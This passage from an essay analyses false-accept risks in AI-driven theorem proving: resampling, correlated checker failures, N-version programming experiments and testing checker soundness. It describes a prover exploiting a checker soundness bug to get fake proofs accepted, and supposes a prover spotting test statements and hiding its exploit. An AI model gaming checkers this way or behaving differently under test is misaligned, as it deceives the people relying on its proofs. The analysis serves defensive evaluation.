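| 1,000 | 0.1% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 92% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 54% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 15% |

The 63 percent figure assumes that the attempts are independent. Suppose instead that there is a 10 percent chance that the checker has a bug the prover can reach and that, if so, each attempt hits it with probability one in 100,000. The average risk per attempt is still one in a million, but e never rises above 10 percent, because there is a 90 percent chance that the checker has no such bug.

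More attempts usually raise g too. If every attempt at a statement has the same chance of producing a genuine proof and the same chance of producing a fake, the first accepted object is just as likely to be genuine after a million attempts as after one. But when some statements are easier than others, the share of accepted proofs that are genuine can fall as attempts increase. Suppose 50 statements are easy and another 50 are beyond the prover. After a thousand attempts at each, the prover has proved the easy ones and has almost certainly found no fakes. After a million attempts at each, it has found fakes for about 32 of the hard ones, so only 61 percent of the accepted proofs are genuine, and nearly all those found after the first thousand attempts are fake. A recipient should therefore ask how long the prover searched before the checker accepted something.

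Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in programming. They had language models write up to 200 solutions to each task, accepted the first one that passed a basic set of tests, and then checked it with a much larger set. The share of wrong solutions among the accepted ones rose with the number of attempts, because the models solved the easy tasks early. In one comparison, if a wrong solution does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best policy for all four models was to stop after at most five attempts, even if computation is free.

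Stroebl and colleagues treated proof checkers as an exception, reasoning that any proof a checker accepts is guaranteed to be correct. That assumption no longer holds after the bugs of 2025 and 2026. In Vamshi and Yang's audit, most of the additional proofs gained by making more independent attempts were fake.

### Why an exploit is worth more than a proof

A prover can use a proof of False to earn credit for every theorem, not just one. Suppose a prover needs 10,000 attempts on average to prove a hard theorem and a million to find a soundness bug. Finding the bug then takes as many attempts as proving 100 theorems. In a training run with 1,000 such theorems, proving them all would take about 10 million attempts, while finding the bug and using it 1,000 times would take about one million.

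The prover doesn't have to plan to exploit a soundness bug in the checker, because training can reinforce a trick that works on every statement much more often than an argument that works on only one. Good mathematical techniques also carry over between theorems, but none of them can prove every statement, including the false ones.

Once a prover has a general exploit and uses it whenever it gets stuck, e is close to 1 for every later statement. Suppose a company publishes 300 accepted proofs, each with a 99 percent chance of being genuine. If the fakes are unrelated accidents, we should expect about three of them. But the 1 percent could also be the chance that the prover found an exploit and used it throughout, so that either all 300 proofs are genuine or none is. The expected number of fakes is the same, but a careful study of any one proof would then show whether they are all fake. Examining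 a few proofs closely is therefore a better defence against a general exploit than against scattered accidents.

### Adding a second checker

With a second checker, the search has to find something that both programs accept. If each had an e of 0.1 and their failures were independent, the combined e would be 0.01. With g = 0.1, the probability that an accepted proof is genuine would rise from 53 to 92 percent.

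If the checkers are not independent, the combined e depends on the chance that the second checker accepts a fake proof that the first has already accepted. If the second accepts half of those fakes, the combined e is 0.05 and the probability is only 69 percent. De Moura's case for running several checkers depends on that chance being small, but it was 1 for the fake that exploited the flaw shared by Lean and nanoda.

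Engineers faced the same question when they proposed N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and a system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a large test of whether such programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson gave one specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, and told them not to discuss it with one another. Each student wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system that had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

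Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random tests and compared their results with those of an extensively tested reference program. A program failed a test if any of its 241 yes-or-no results was wrong. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts the expected number at 127 if the programs had failed independently, about a tenth as many. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

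The published counts also show that when one program failed a test, another picked at random failed it about 1.8 percent of the time. If failures had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.05 percent, or some 36 times lower. Even so, the second program would have caught 98 percent of the first program's errors.

Programs written by people who had no contact with each other can still fail together if some inputs are harder than others. Suppose each program has a 50 percent chance of getting one input in 1,000 wrong, and every other input is easy. Each program then fails on one input in 2,000. If the failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in 4 million, but they do so on one in 4,000. In the experiment, more than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Four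 students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers.

The result annoyed some supporters of N-version programming, especially Algirdas Avizienis and his former students. They objected that the student programmers' methods were casual, the testing was inadequate and the problem was too small. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments, where the critics had reported failure rates. They also pointed to a NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities, which used a method close to the critics' and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

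The critics had also cited an experiment in which programs rarely contained identical faults. Knight and Leveson replied that two programs can fail on the same input even when their faults look unrelated and are in different parts of the programs. Likewise, finding no common mistake in the source code of two proof checkers' kernels doesn't rule out a file that would make both accept an invalid proof.

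*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 23 AI models, each of which wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust from the original specification. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the entrance test, and 27 of those never failed in a million further tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected. The main cause was that many programs used the circle through three points when they needed the smallest circle containing them, which can be different. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs by models from different companies.

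Anyone who asks several AI models to write Lean kernels should be wary of counting each one as a separate check, because the kernels may fail on the same inputs. Redundancy still helped when Ron and colleagues took the majority vote of every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and the worst group failed 419 tests, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) had similarly concluded from a review of earlier work that using different programs improves reliability, but that nobody can assume the programs fail independently.

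Proof checking has one advantage over these voting systems, since a single correct rejection is enough if the recipient insists that all the checkers accept. It also has a serious disadvantage, because both experiments used random inputs, while a prover trained to get its proofs accepted steers towards inputs the checkers will accept. The 98 percent figure therefore doesn't apply to such a prover. If even one kind of file fools both checkers, a long search may find it, however rarely it would come up by chance.

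### Can testing show that a checker is sound?

Kang and Kim argue that testing can't establish that a checker is sound, because soundness means handling every possible file correctly. One wrongly accepted file refutes soundness, but no list of correctly handled files proves it, because the list always leaves out others. By contrast, one example is enough to show that a statement has a proof, and a machine can check that example in a finite time. Logicians call existence claims of this kind Σ₁ and universal claims like soundness Π₁.

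Kang and Kim prove that using a more intelligent AI to search for bugs changes only the order in which the search tries its candidates. If no algorithm can decide a class of problems, any search that stops after a computable number of attempts will miss the answer in infinitely many cases where one exists. So when a team of agents finds no soundness bug, we can't tell from that alone whether the kernel is sound or the agents stopped too early. The theorem is about methods that have to work for all programs, so it doesn't rule out proving a particular kernel sound. Such a proof can cover infinitely many files because it shows that no single step of the program can lead from a good state to a bad one.

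The opposing view is that a kernel is a small program with a finite number of bugs. Each correct repair removes at least one, so if clever people and AI systems keep attacking the kernel, they should eventually remove every bug. A stricter version is that a real computer has finite memory and therefore a finite number of states, so in principle one could check them all. Kang and Kim accept this but reply that nobody could carry out the check. A memory of n bits has 2ⁿ possible states, and for a single kilobyte that number has more than 2,400 digits.

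Littlewood and colleagues also assume that a program starts with finitely many faults, but they add that the ones causing the most failures tend to show up first. The remaining faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves the program less. In a study they cite of large IBM systems, a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Adversarial testing can find such faults without waiting for ordinary use to trigger them, as Stérin's agents did in Rocq.

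Repairs can also introduce new faults, and Littlewood and colleagues see no limit to the damage a bad repair could do. They therefore think it safest to treat a repaired program as a new one and count only the tests it has passed since the repair. By that standard, the Lean kernel lost most of its testing record several times in the summer of 2026. The standard seems too strict for a one-line change that many people have reviewed, but it is reasonable for a large overhaul.

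The two views are compatible. Kang and Kim establish that a record of passed tests never amounts to a proof of soundness. They don't show that any particular kernel is unsound, or that testing is useless. The argument from finitely many bugs gives good reason to expect e to fall as people test and repair a stable kernel. The kernel may even become sound, although tests couldn't show when this had happened. For most decisions it is enough that e is much smaller than g, and testing can provide evidence of that.

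We can estimate e by giving the prover statements we know to be false. If the logic is consistent, these statements have no genuine proofs, so any proof the checker accepts is fake. According to Littlewood and colleagues, we need about 4,600 trials without a failure to be 99 percent confident that the failure rate is at most one in 1,000, and about 46,000 for one in 10,000. Since e describes a whole search, each trial should give the prover as much computation as a real problem would. This is feasible for short searches but not for searches that prove famous conjectures.

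Such estimates hold only if the trials resemble real use. A prover might detect that 0 = 1 is a test and stop, or use its exploit only on problems where it has come close to a proof. The false statements should therefore look like real problems. Testers could take recent theorems that the prover hasn't seen, negate some of them, and mix the negations with the originals.
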